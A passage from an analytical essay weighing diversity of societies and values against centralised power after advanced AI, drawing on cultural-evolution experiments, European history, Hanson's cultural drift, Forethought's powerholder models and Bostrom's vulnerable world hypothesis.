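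The model also helps to explain which kind of uniformity is dangerous. If everyone uses the new treatment, they keep producing evidence about it and can still find out if it is bad, but if everyone uses the old one, nobody produces evidence about the new one. People under the flawed constitution are in the second position because nobody lives without the limit.

The researchers' task is much easier than that of real societies because they are all assumed to want their patients to recover and to agree on what recovery is. Two societies could look at the same way of life and disagree about whether it was a success.

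### An experiment with partly connected groups

People who are inventing something can also combine each other's ideas. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether full contact helps them do this. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six, and each student had 72 attempts to mix a virtual remedy for a virus, choosing three ingredients each time.

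The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures, two of which each produced a new ingredient. Each new ingredient opened a separate path, A or B, along which better mixtures unlocked further ingredients. To progress beyond the third ingredient on either path, a group had to combine the third ingredients from both.

In half of the groups, everyone saw all the others' remedies after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs. The members of a pair saw each other's work, and halfway through the experiment individuals began occasionally visiting other pairs.

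| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

There were twelve groups of each kind, so the last row means seven groups against none. The fully connected groups did better at first because good ideas spread quickly. Students adopted a new ingredient within two attempts almost 70% of the time. But this led everyone down the same path. These groups reached their best remedy after 35 attempts on average and then stopped improving, because going back to explore the other path would have lowered their scores. Pairs that had worked separately could share what they had found on different paths.

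Separation didn't always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but everyone converged on a better remedy after one visit revealed it.

The task favoured partial contact by design, because the best remedies required ingredients from both paths. Derex and Boyd point out that an earlier experiment found the opposite. Its participants searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere on it, so a group stuck in a mediocre place could escape in one move. Partial contact therefore matters most when early choices restrict later ones, as they probably do for constitutions and economies.

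Copying was also easy in the experiment, whereas real communities can forget how to do things. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) allows for this with a simulation in which complex skills are harder to copy accurately. A single large population kept its skills but produced too little variety. Dividing the population into many tiny groups produced plenty of variety, but the groups kept losing what they had learned, so an intermediate number of groups did best.

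Another drawback is that groups exploring different paths don't all do equally well. Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, simulated the remedy task and found that every feature of a network that sped up discovery also widened the gap between its best and worst performers. The gap eventually closed as discoveries spread.

### Europe's divided states

Europe after Rome is the best-known historical case of partly connected groups. The Roman Empire ruled perhaps four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later state held a similar share for long, whereas China repeatedly reunited. The economic historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that competition between Europe's states encouraged them to copy useful innovations and discouraged rulers from stifling them. For example, when Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, perhaps 200,000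 French Protestants took their skills to England, the Netherlands, Prussia and elsewhere.

Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), adds that political division helped Europe because its scholars stayed in contact. They wrote to one another across borders, often in Latin, so a thinker whose books were banned at home could publish abroad and reach readers across Europe. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) makes the strongest claim, that modern economic growth depended on no one rebuilding an empire on Rome's scale in Europe.

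Christopher Columbus is a favourite example. Portugal turned him down, and he eventually found backing in Spain. A single European emperor could have ended the project with one refusal. But the Portuguese experts were right that Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and his crew survived only because an unknown continent was in the way. In this case, having several states helped by letting one of them make a bet that good advisers would have rejected. (It also led to catastrophe for the people who already lived there.)

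*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Lin and Sng, 2023) supports parts of the thesis with simulations of how states would grow across a realistic map of Eurasia. In the simulations, mountains and other obstacles were enough to keep Europe divided and let China unite, though the distribution of fertile land could produce the same pattern. This explains why Europe was divided, but it doesn't show that division caused innovation.

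Serafinelli and Tabellini come closer to testing that in *Creativity over Time and Space*. They traced thousands of notable people born in Europe between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries and found that cities attracted and produced more creative people after gaining institutions that protected economic and political freedom. This fits Mokyr's account, but it suggests that what mattered was local freedom, which a large state could in principle also grant. Ko, Koyama and Sng, in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), find that unity had advantages. China taxed its people more lightly than European states did and its population grew faster in peacetime, but it was more vulnerable to sudden population collapses. This is better evidence for premise 2 than for premise 4.

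Other historians explain Europe's rise differently. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until nearly 1800, and that Britain pulled ahead because of conveniently placed coal and the resources of the Americas. India was also divided for much of its history and had no industrial revolution of its own. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialised. There has been only one original industrial revolution, so no statistical method can cleanly separate its causes.

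Division also led to many deaths. The Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Voigtländer and Voth argue in *Gifts of Mars* (2013) that war and the diseases armies spread kept Europe's population down, which left more land for each survivor and raised wages. If they are right, Europe's early prosperity came partly from these deaths, and measures of it overstate how much its states learned from one another.

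### Decay without competitors

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a world government might decay because it would have no neighbours to copy or fear. Some systems, such as competitive industries and life on Earth as a whole, keep producing new solutions. Others, such as individual organisms, legal codes and large computer programs, tend to become rigid. Each hurried change to a program ties together parts that used to be separate, which makes the next change harder, and eventually the program's owners replace it. Hanson suspects that governments become rigid in the same way. A rival can replace an ordinary state that decays, but a world government would have no rival to replace it.

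Hanson's examples are suggestive, but he chose them himself, and the evidence on firms is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but their chance of dying in a given year doesn't appear to depend on their age. He also cites research on whether innovation peaks at an intermediate level of competition, which would mean that adding competitors doesn't always help. Rigid systems can also sometimes be repaired, as when the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified. His code later shaped the law of much of Europe.

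Better evidence that states age comes from Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes, Luke Kemp and Chi Xu (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They studied hundreds of premodern states using survival analysis, which doctors and engineers use to measure how the risk of death or breakdown changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. They suggest that this might be due to environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity or elites who enriched themselves at everyone else's expense, but they can't tell which with this method.

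The finding supports Hanson less than it first appears to. These states had neighbours, so exposure to competition evidently didn't stop them from growing more fragile with age. Some may have ended because a younger rival conquered them, a danger that a world government would not face. The levelling off also means that the oldest states did not keep growing more fragile. Finally, premodern states relied on human officials, whereas a government run by AGI could keep resetting its systems to a tested version, if the methods described earlier for preventing drift work.

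If Hanson is right, decay weakens premise 1, because a decaying government won't last forever. But its collapse might not help anyone. A decaying Roman province could fall to people with working institutions of their own, whereas the subjects of a world government that collapsed after a long, mediocre peace would all lose their institutions at once.

### Cultural drift

Hanson's other argument applies even without a world government. In *Our Big Oops* he claims that cultures improve mainly through natural selection, in which groups with harmful customs shrink or disappear and groups with better ones replace them. Selection can keep customs useful only if there are enough different cultures, and enough of them fail, to keep pace with changes in customs and circumstances.

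Hanson argues that these conditions were good three hundred years ago, when hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed slowly and faced frequent war, famine and disease. Since then, he says, most of them have merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now hardly ever die because of peace and wealth, while activists change norms quickly for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson compares culture to a car, which will probably drift off the road if it goes too fast, the road is too winding or the driver reacts too slowly.

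He accepts that technology and business practices are still improving fast, because a single firm can try something new. He worries about norms that individuals can't easily change alone, such as those about marriage and schooling. He thinks falling birth rates are the clearest sign that such norms have drifted. If the trend continues, he expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop, until insular religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, dominate after a few centuries.

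The game of Go offers a small, measurable example of declining variety. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that opening moves after the Second World War were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and became less varied as players joined fewer, larger ones. Hanson offers no comparable measurement of how alike the world's elites have become. Birth rates have fallen in countries as different as South Korea, Iran and Brazil. He could attribute this to a shared culture, but contraception, education and city life might have had the same effect in cultures that remained quite distinct.

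Hanson's forecast that innovation will end is also open to question. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an interviewer who broadly agrees with him about cultural drift calls this forecast the weakest part of his case. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who warned that his results were not a forecast. Boyd, who co-wrote the remedy experiment, thinks that universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson also allows that AI might do the inventing, but notes that it wouldn't by itself stop norms from drifting.

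Even if the diagnosis is right, more independent societies may not be the remedy. Hanson, the leading advocate of cultural competition, thinks that splitting the world into many insular groups would help, but that it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he calls a more effective form of government the most promising solution he knows. He favours *futarchy*, his own proposal, in which a society chooses a measurable goal and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve it. He admits that such governments might grow larger, weaken competition and make the drift worse if they pursued the wrong goals. He would therefore accept a large role for central authority if it had the right aim.

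### What competition rewards

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that competition between societies rewards power and fertility, which need not make a society good. A group that doubles every twenty years grows nearly 33,000-fold in three centuries, so 300,000 people would become almost ten billion if all their descendants stayed in the group. They would grow just as much whether their way of life was admirable or cruel. Conquest is no better a test of goodness, since it shows only which side had the stronger army.

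*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if fertile, illiberal groups replace a liberal culture that has stopped having children, selection is working as it should. Anyone who regrets the outcome must be judging it by liberal values, so the appeal to evolution adds nothing to the argument. Hanson replied that people do value things about their culture that they would lose, and that the fall of such a widespread culture would be destructive. But this reply concedes the main point, which is that Hanson's selection favours whatever helps a culture last and won't necessarily favour the other things people care about.

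Mill and MacAskill can answer that they were relying on a different process. In an experiment in living, people look at how others live and decide whether to copy them. A way of life can spread through copying even if its followers don't conquer anyone or have larger families. But conquest and population growth operate at the same time as copying, so it matters which is faster.

Suppose one society is better to live in, but another has more children, so that its population would grow 1% a year faster if nobody moved. Each year some of its people move to the better society and adopt its customs, including its smaller families. In the long run, the better society's share of the total population is

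migration rate ÷ growth advantage

If 0.5% of the fertile society's people leave each year, half of all people end up in the better society. If 0.1% leave, its share is a tenth, and if the fertile society closes its borders, the share falls towards zero. If more than 1% leave each year, nearly everyone eventually lives in the better society. Fertility therefore doesn't have to decide the outcome, provided that people can leave and that the better society will admit them. (Copying the better society's customs at home would have the same effect as moving.)

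Letting people choose where to live is still an imperfect way to judge societies. People might move towards wealth and comfort and away from something more valuable, and a population that wants a mediocre life will choose one. Those who can't move, such as animals or owned digital minds, have no influence on the result. But a society's success in attracting people at least depends on how well it treats those who can leave, while its success through conquest or high birth rates may not.

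Correction also has to happen before one society conquers another. If the fertile society can invade, it doesn't need to persuade anyone, and unchecked competition could leave only the most aggressive societies. MacAskill's exploratory world therefore needs, as well as variety, something to stop strong societies from conquering weak ones and rulers from trapping their subjects. Independent societies may be unable to provide that protection without a common authority or a treaty that the strongest of them will obey.

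## Disagreement about values among those who hold power

Societies with different institutions can still have the same values. Ten countries could have ten different constitutions and all treat digital minds as property, because nobody who governs them thinks such minds matter. They could compare their taxes and schools for a thousand years without discovering this mistake, since none of them would be looking for it. Conversely, the inhabitants of a singleton can disagree about values.

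Experiments with institutions mostly show people how to get what they already want. If everyone with power has the same values, the future depends on those values being right, or on the people who hold them noticing that they are wrong. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how much a wider range of values would help, by asking how many *powerholders* (people or groups with a real share of control over the long-run future) would be best. The answer depends largely on whether powerholders who disagree can make deals.

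### Trading across moral disagreements

A *moral trade* is an exchange that parties with different values each judge to be an improvement. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, while Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets much more of what they care about. Opponents can also trade. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control each planned to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, they could agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

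Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians want to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want. The minority can get these galaxies because the majority will trade them away for little in return.

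Trade works much less well when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Suppose Annie and Bob each want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Although Annie's values look more like Bob's, she can probably make a better deal with Claudia, because no act of worship serves both gods.

The problem is worst when values are *linear* in resources, meaning that twice the resources always achieve twice the value. People with linear values always want more resources, so they may be unwilling to give any up for little in return. They can sometimes agree on a use that suits them both, such as creating beings who are both blissful, which one party values, and wise, which the other values. But this can at most double what two equal parties would achieve separately, and there is probably no single use that is nearly ideal for a hundred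 different value systems.

Trust is another obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't eating meat in secret, and that he wasn't about to give it up anyway. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts much easier to enforce, which would help more with the first problem than the second.

Some deals also have to be made early. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. Two powers with equal chances of dominating the world might both prefer a guaranteed half, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. This is an exception to the case for keeping options open, because waiting would make the deal impossible.

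### Rare people with the right values

The first model has three kinds of powerholders. *Bodhisattvas*, named after the Buddhist term for those who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model treats as the best use of space. *Rivals* want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as leaving them untouched or filling them with copies of themselves. *Easygoers*, who are much more common than either, want a good life in the Milky Way and don't much care what happens elsewhere.

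An auction then divides up space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap, distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. The fraction of the possible value that civilisation achieves is therefore

bodhisattvas ÷ (bodhisattvas + rivals)

and is close to zero if there are neither. Let *p* be the chance that a powerholder is a bodhisattva and *q* the chance that they are a rival. With *N* powerholders, the expected fraction is

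*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies. The term before it is the share that bodhisattvas can expect if at least one does. The table gives the results when 1 in 10,000 powerholders is a bodhisattva.

| Powerholders | Rivals are 1 in 10,000 | Rivals are 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
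| 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1% |

When there are few powerholders, each additional one raises the chance that the group includes a bodhisattva. The curve flattens once somebody is almost certain to want the distant galaxies, because adding people then brings in bodhisattvas and rivals in fixed proportions. If the two are equally common, a million powerholders include about a hundred of each, and ten million include about a thousand of each, so the bodhisattvas' share is about half in both cases. Adding more people then makes the result more predictable but doesn't improve the average. If rivals are a hundred times as common as bodhisattvas, the curve flattens much sooner and at a much lower level.

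The improvement from 0.01% to 50% comes entirely from trade. If every powerholder received an equal part of space and kept it, bodhisattvas would control 0.01% of space on average, however many powerholders there were. The model therefore supports diversity only where people can trade things they value differently.

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of those would start with the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a share of bodhisattvas between 1 in a million and 1 in 4. If the figure is 1 in 100, a few hundred powerholders are enough, but if it is 1 in a million, even a million may be too few. If each order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely, every tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the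 same expected value, until the gains run out at 100,000 to a million.

### Goods that everyone values a little

If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference. But rivals may share some values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Above all, each wants to fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves, and nobody cares about anyone else's copies. Everyone also values flourishing civilisations a little, wherever they are and whoever provides the resources. *Moral public good* is Forethought's term for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons.

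Suppose each person's satisfaction is

*x* + *my*

where *x* is what they spend on their own copies, *y* is what everyone together spends on flourishing civilisations, and *m* is how much a person values a unit of spending on the shared good compared with a unit on their own private good. If *m* is 0.001, a galaxy of flourishing people is worth a thousandth as much to each person as a galaxy of their own copies.

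With one galaxy each, people who spend everything on themselves get a satisfaction of 1. If all *N* people instead spend everything on the shared good, *y* equals *N*, so each gets *mN*. Everyone does at least as well by pooling their resources if *mN* ≥ 1, or

*N* ≥ 1 ÷ *m*

When *m* is 0.001, pooling therefore needs at least a thousand people. With a million, each person's satisfaction is 1,000 instead of 1, even though they are all almost completely selfish. Forethought guesses that *m* is between one in a million and one, with each order of magnitude equally likely, so in this model too, having more powerholders is better, up to about a million.

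But each person does better still by letting the others contribute. If everyone else does, someone who keeps their galaxy gets 1,000.999 instead of 1,000. Voluntary contracts don't reliably solve this. Forethought modelled a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign it and pay $1 each. With 100 million people and an *m* of 0.00001, a successful contract would give each signatory benefits worth $900, but the chance of getting enough signatures would be only 0.001%. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to contribute.

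For this reason Forethought favours spreading power widely among people with different values, but keeping one government, or a fairly small number, that can tax people for goods they vote for. On this model, a million independent states would be worse, despite their diverse values, because they would have no way to make anyone contribute to those goods.

The case for more powerholders also depends on how people divide their resources between private wants and shared goods. If people value extra private resources less the more they have, a dictator will soon have little private use for another galaxy and may fund the shared good instead. A million people who can't coordinate have a million sets of private wants to satisfy first, so they may contribute less in total than the dictator would. If people always give a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared goods, as many seem to today, neither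 coordination nor the number of powerholders affects the total.

Forethought also describes a speculative reason why even a dictator with linear values might fund the shared good. If the universe contains many distant beings who reason as the dictator does, the dictator's decision to fund it is evidence that they are funding it too. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act.

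Finally, the goods people agree on might not be the best ones, or even good. People might spend resources on punishing wrongdoers excessively. Some might also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. For example, a nationalist who values the nation's glory a hundred times as much as flourishing in general would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people on Earth.

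### Arguing with equals

Powerholders may also change one another's minds. A lone dictator might be surrounded only by people who depend on the dictator's favour and so have strong reason to agree. A small group with one ideology could have the same problem. Powerholders who don't answer to one another can argue more freely, and Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from increasing their number from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. But they would have to spend time with one another, not just with friends and flattering AI systems.

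A larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual and important moral insight. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, as early opposition to slavery was. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"*, add that people with different temperaments, such as a fierce campaigner for justice and a kind, empathetic friend, may be more likely to reach the right moral conclusion together.

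People without power could also have these insights, but they might lack the advanced AI needed to develop their ideas, and powerholders might ignore them. A single powerholder could also make up for the absence of many others by telling AI systems to build the best case for every known value system and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this. In a group of more than about ten thousand powerholders, at least one probably would, so adding more people would bring little further benefit.

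This is the least quantified part of the case, but the only one in which diversity changes what people want. In the first two models, people only trade according to values they already have.

### Destroyers and threats

The more powerholders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do something terrible. Forethought's last model adds *destroyers*, any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero, for example by triggering the collapse of the vacuum. Adding them to the first model, with bodhisattvas and rivals each at 1 in 10,000, gives these expected fractions of the possible value:

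| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers are 1 in a million | Destroyers are 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | Almost 0% |

Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would be destroyers, which in this model makes about ten thousand the best number of powerholders. It gives this model less weight than the others because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. The other powerholders might, for instance, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment.

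Powerholders can also do harm by making threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over his galaxies. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he is worse off than if Alice had never had any power. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. If people carry out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade achieves.

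A common legal system could forbid extortion, but whoever controls it could also forbid other things. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban what a minority values most. It gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are criminalised even though someone who cares only about pleasure might consider them the best goods money can buy.

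### How many powerholders

Combining the models, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, or roughly one in 800,000 to one in 8,000 people alive today. The models therefore give a strong reason to avoid rule by a few people, but almost no reason to give power to everyone.

Forethought doesn't regard the range as a complete answer, because the result is very sensitive to guesses such as the proportion of bodhisattvas. The result also assumes that the correct values are linear in resources, and diversity is probably more useful if they aren't. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of seizing it, and the kind of person who tends to succeed in doing so. Given these omissions, Forethought thinks the best number of people to hold power is probably higher than the range suggests.

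The models also assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. The members of a small group that seized power would almost certainly be more alike. They might all work for one AI company or serve in one president's administration, and they would have chosen one another partly for loyalty and shared aims. If a thousand powerholders belonged to ten circles, each with a single set of values, the first model would count them as only ten, and its expected result would be 0.1% instead of 9%.

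This is less of a problem when power is concentrated in a large class, such as everyone who owns substantial capital, because its members didn't choose one another. Forethought therefore considers coups by small groups a more important danger than growing inequality of wealth. A coup that needed the cooperation of both an AI company and a government would at least involve two groups with different outlooks.

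### Giving bad values a share

Diversity guarantees that some power will go to people with bad values. In the first model, half of the distant galaxies go to rivals even when everything works, while a bodhisattva ruling alone would use them all well. But a single ruler does better on average than a million powerholders only if the ruler has more than a 50% chance of being a bodhisattva. For a randomly chosen ruler, the chance is 0.01%. Anyone who defends rule by one person or party on these grounds therefore needs a very reliable way to choose that person or party, and a coup is unlikely to be one.

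The objection is more serious when bad values cause active harm. The rivals in the model only waste their galaxies, but some powerholders might fill theirs with suffering. MacAskill estimates that suffering and other bad things should count for four to ten times as much as comparable good things. If they count for ten times as much, using 5% of resources to cause suffering would cancel out the good done with another 50%. If anyone is likely to use resources this way, a good future needs limits on what powerholders may do, as well as a mixture of values.

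### Whether reflection would settle the matter

If everyone would eventually reach the right values, powerholders would not need to differ in theirs. Even a dictator might work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* believed this. In its favour, people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, many of their disagreements are about facts, and advanced AI could correct their mistakes and do billions of years' worth of reflection for them.

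Forethought doubts that current agreement about values will last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate values can agree on pursuing them. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate values directly, someone who wants the greatest possible pleasure and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied may aim for very different worlds. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more.

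Past convergence in values may also have resulted partly from pressure. The Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values might have spread because they suited industrial economies. If so, they may not last when human labour has no economic value.

Like the immortal dictator described earlier, people might learn which values are right and not care, or choose advisers who never question their basic beliefs.

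Forethought has also discussed handing important decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality, on the grounds that they would be less likely than humans to make horrendous moral errors. This might work if the systems were good enough. But if they all had the same values, the future would again depend on one value system being right. Only someone who already trusts the systems' judgement could therefore accept the proposal as an alternative to moral diversity.

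These arguments don't show that convergence is impossible, and the case for diversity depends on limited convergence. Having more powerholders helps when the right values are rare but not absent. If everyone would become a bodhisattva, *p* is 1 and one powerholder is enough to achieve everything. If nobody would, *p* is 0 and the first model gives zero however many powerholders there are.

### If no values are correct

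The models refer to the "correct" values, but MacAskill says that people who think there are none can still use them by replacing "correct" values with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. A bodhisattva is then someone who would reach the same preferences as them after ideal reflection.

But that change could make bodhisattvas extremely rare. Two people who both became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts, they have little reason to reach the same answer. Under the first model, each of them would then gain very little. The public-goods model is less affected, because it requires only that people place some small value on the same things.

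Someone who expected no agreement might conclude that they should seek as much power as possible. Forethought gives the example of a person who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. By that person's standards, this raises the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what they could achieve with total control. They would probably accomplish more by acting as if people's values do tend to converge, because if they do, that person's efforts could improve a future that was already worth much more to them.

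That answer is good for almost everyone, but not for the few people who might be able to take control of everything. A president or the head of an AI company who was sure of their own values, and who expected nobody else to come to share them, would gain enormously by their own standards from ruling alone. In the models, such a person has little reason to share power, so the reasons would have to come from fairness, doubt about their own values, or other people's ability to stop them.

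## Risks that more independent actors make worse

Forethought gave its model of destroyers little weight because it doubted that one person could ruin the future for everyone. People who favour a world government worry that states, laboratories or even individuals will one day be able to do so. If they are right, each extra independent actor is another possible source of disaster, which weakens premise 5.

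### Weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways in which people's efforts combine into something everyone shares. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, the worst contribution determines the outcome for everyone. If the landowners on a low island each maintain one stretch of the sea wall, for example, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the best contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

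Hirshleifer was writing about public goods, but the distinction also applies to catastrophes. The ten societies described earlier face a best-shot case, because civilisation continues if any one of them survives. A *weakest-link case* is a danger that destroys everyone if any single actor triggers it, such as a lethal virus that no border can stop. If *N* actors each have an independent chance *q* of triggering it in a century, the chance that at least one does is

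1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

With a *q* of 1%, the risk is 1% for one actor, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

Hirshleifer also showed that people neglect a shared good less than usual under the weakest-link rule and more than usual under the best-shot rule. A landowner who lets his stretch of wall crumble floods the island whatever his neighbours do, but a laboratory that expects another to find the cure can save its money. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The best-shot result is a problem for supporters of diversity, because each society might leave it to the others to store the seed and tools that survivors would need. The weakest-link result is only slightly reassuring, because the landowners all want to stay dry, whereas a virus might be released by someone who wants people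 to die, or who sincerely thinks the release will help them.

### Combining the two kinds of risk

In the ten-society model, the chance of total collapse was about 0.5% per century for ten diverse societies and 2% for a uniform system that was safer for each inhabitant. Suppose that both worlds also face a weakest-link danger, and that the uniform world has a single authority and so counts as one actor. When *q* is small, the total risks are roughly

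diverse: 0.5% + 10*q*

uniform: 2% + *q*

These are equal when 9*q* is 1.5%, so the diverse world is safer only while *q* is below about 0.17%, or one in 600 per actor per century.

| Chance per actor per century | Ten diverse societies | One uniform world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.17% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.0% |

At 0.5%, the diverse world faces more than twice the uniform world's risk. Nobody can measure a chance as small as one in 600 per century, so careful people could easily disagree about which world is safer.

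Ten is also more societies than the model needs. Three diverse societies have a 0.6% chance of total collapse without the weakest-link danger. With a *q* of 0.5%, their total risk is 2.1%, which is lower than the uniform world's, and they stay ahead until *q* reaches about 0.7%. The first few societies provide nearly all the protection, but each one adds as much danger as the last. (This assumes that larger societies are no more likely to trigger the disaster than smaller ones.)

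The comparison also combines uniformity with centralisation. The first part of each formula depends on how alike the societies are, and the second on how many authorities act independently. Separating uniformity from centralisation gives four totals.

| | Ten independent authorities | One authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Diverse societies** | 0.5% + 10*q* | 0.5% + *q* |
| **Uniform societies** | 2% + 10*q* | 2% + *q* |

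Ten identical countries with separate governments face the weakest-link dangers of many independent actors without the benefits of diversity. Bostrom's good singleton, a single top-level authority that keeps its societies different, would do best if it could exist. Weakest-link dangers are therefore a reason to have fewer independent authorities, but not to make societies alike.

The model treats *q* as fixed, although rivalry might raise it and better technology might lower it. It leaves out the danger that a single authority becomes a permanent tyranny. It also assumes that the actors are governments. If any individual could trigger the disaster, replacing ten national governments with one world government would not reduce the number of people able to do so, and would help only if the world government policed them better.

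### Black balls

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most influential argument that *q* could become large. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the method secret. But he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would have discovered the method anyway. Governments could have banned glass only after several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms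 of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom describes four kinds of danger.

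| Danger | Bostrom's example | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass and batteries | Policing that stops almost every plot |
| Powerful states gain by using a terrible weapon | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | An authority that can bind states |
| Many small harms add up | Global warming of 15–20°C | Rules that every state enforces |
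| A technology has a hidden flaw | An experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | More caution |

On the first danger, Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. Halving their number would help only a little. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of killers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of killers prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one, a range of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, that is 5–10% of the possible disasters, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

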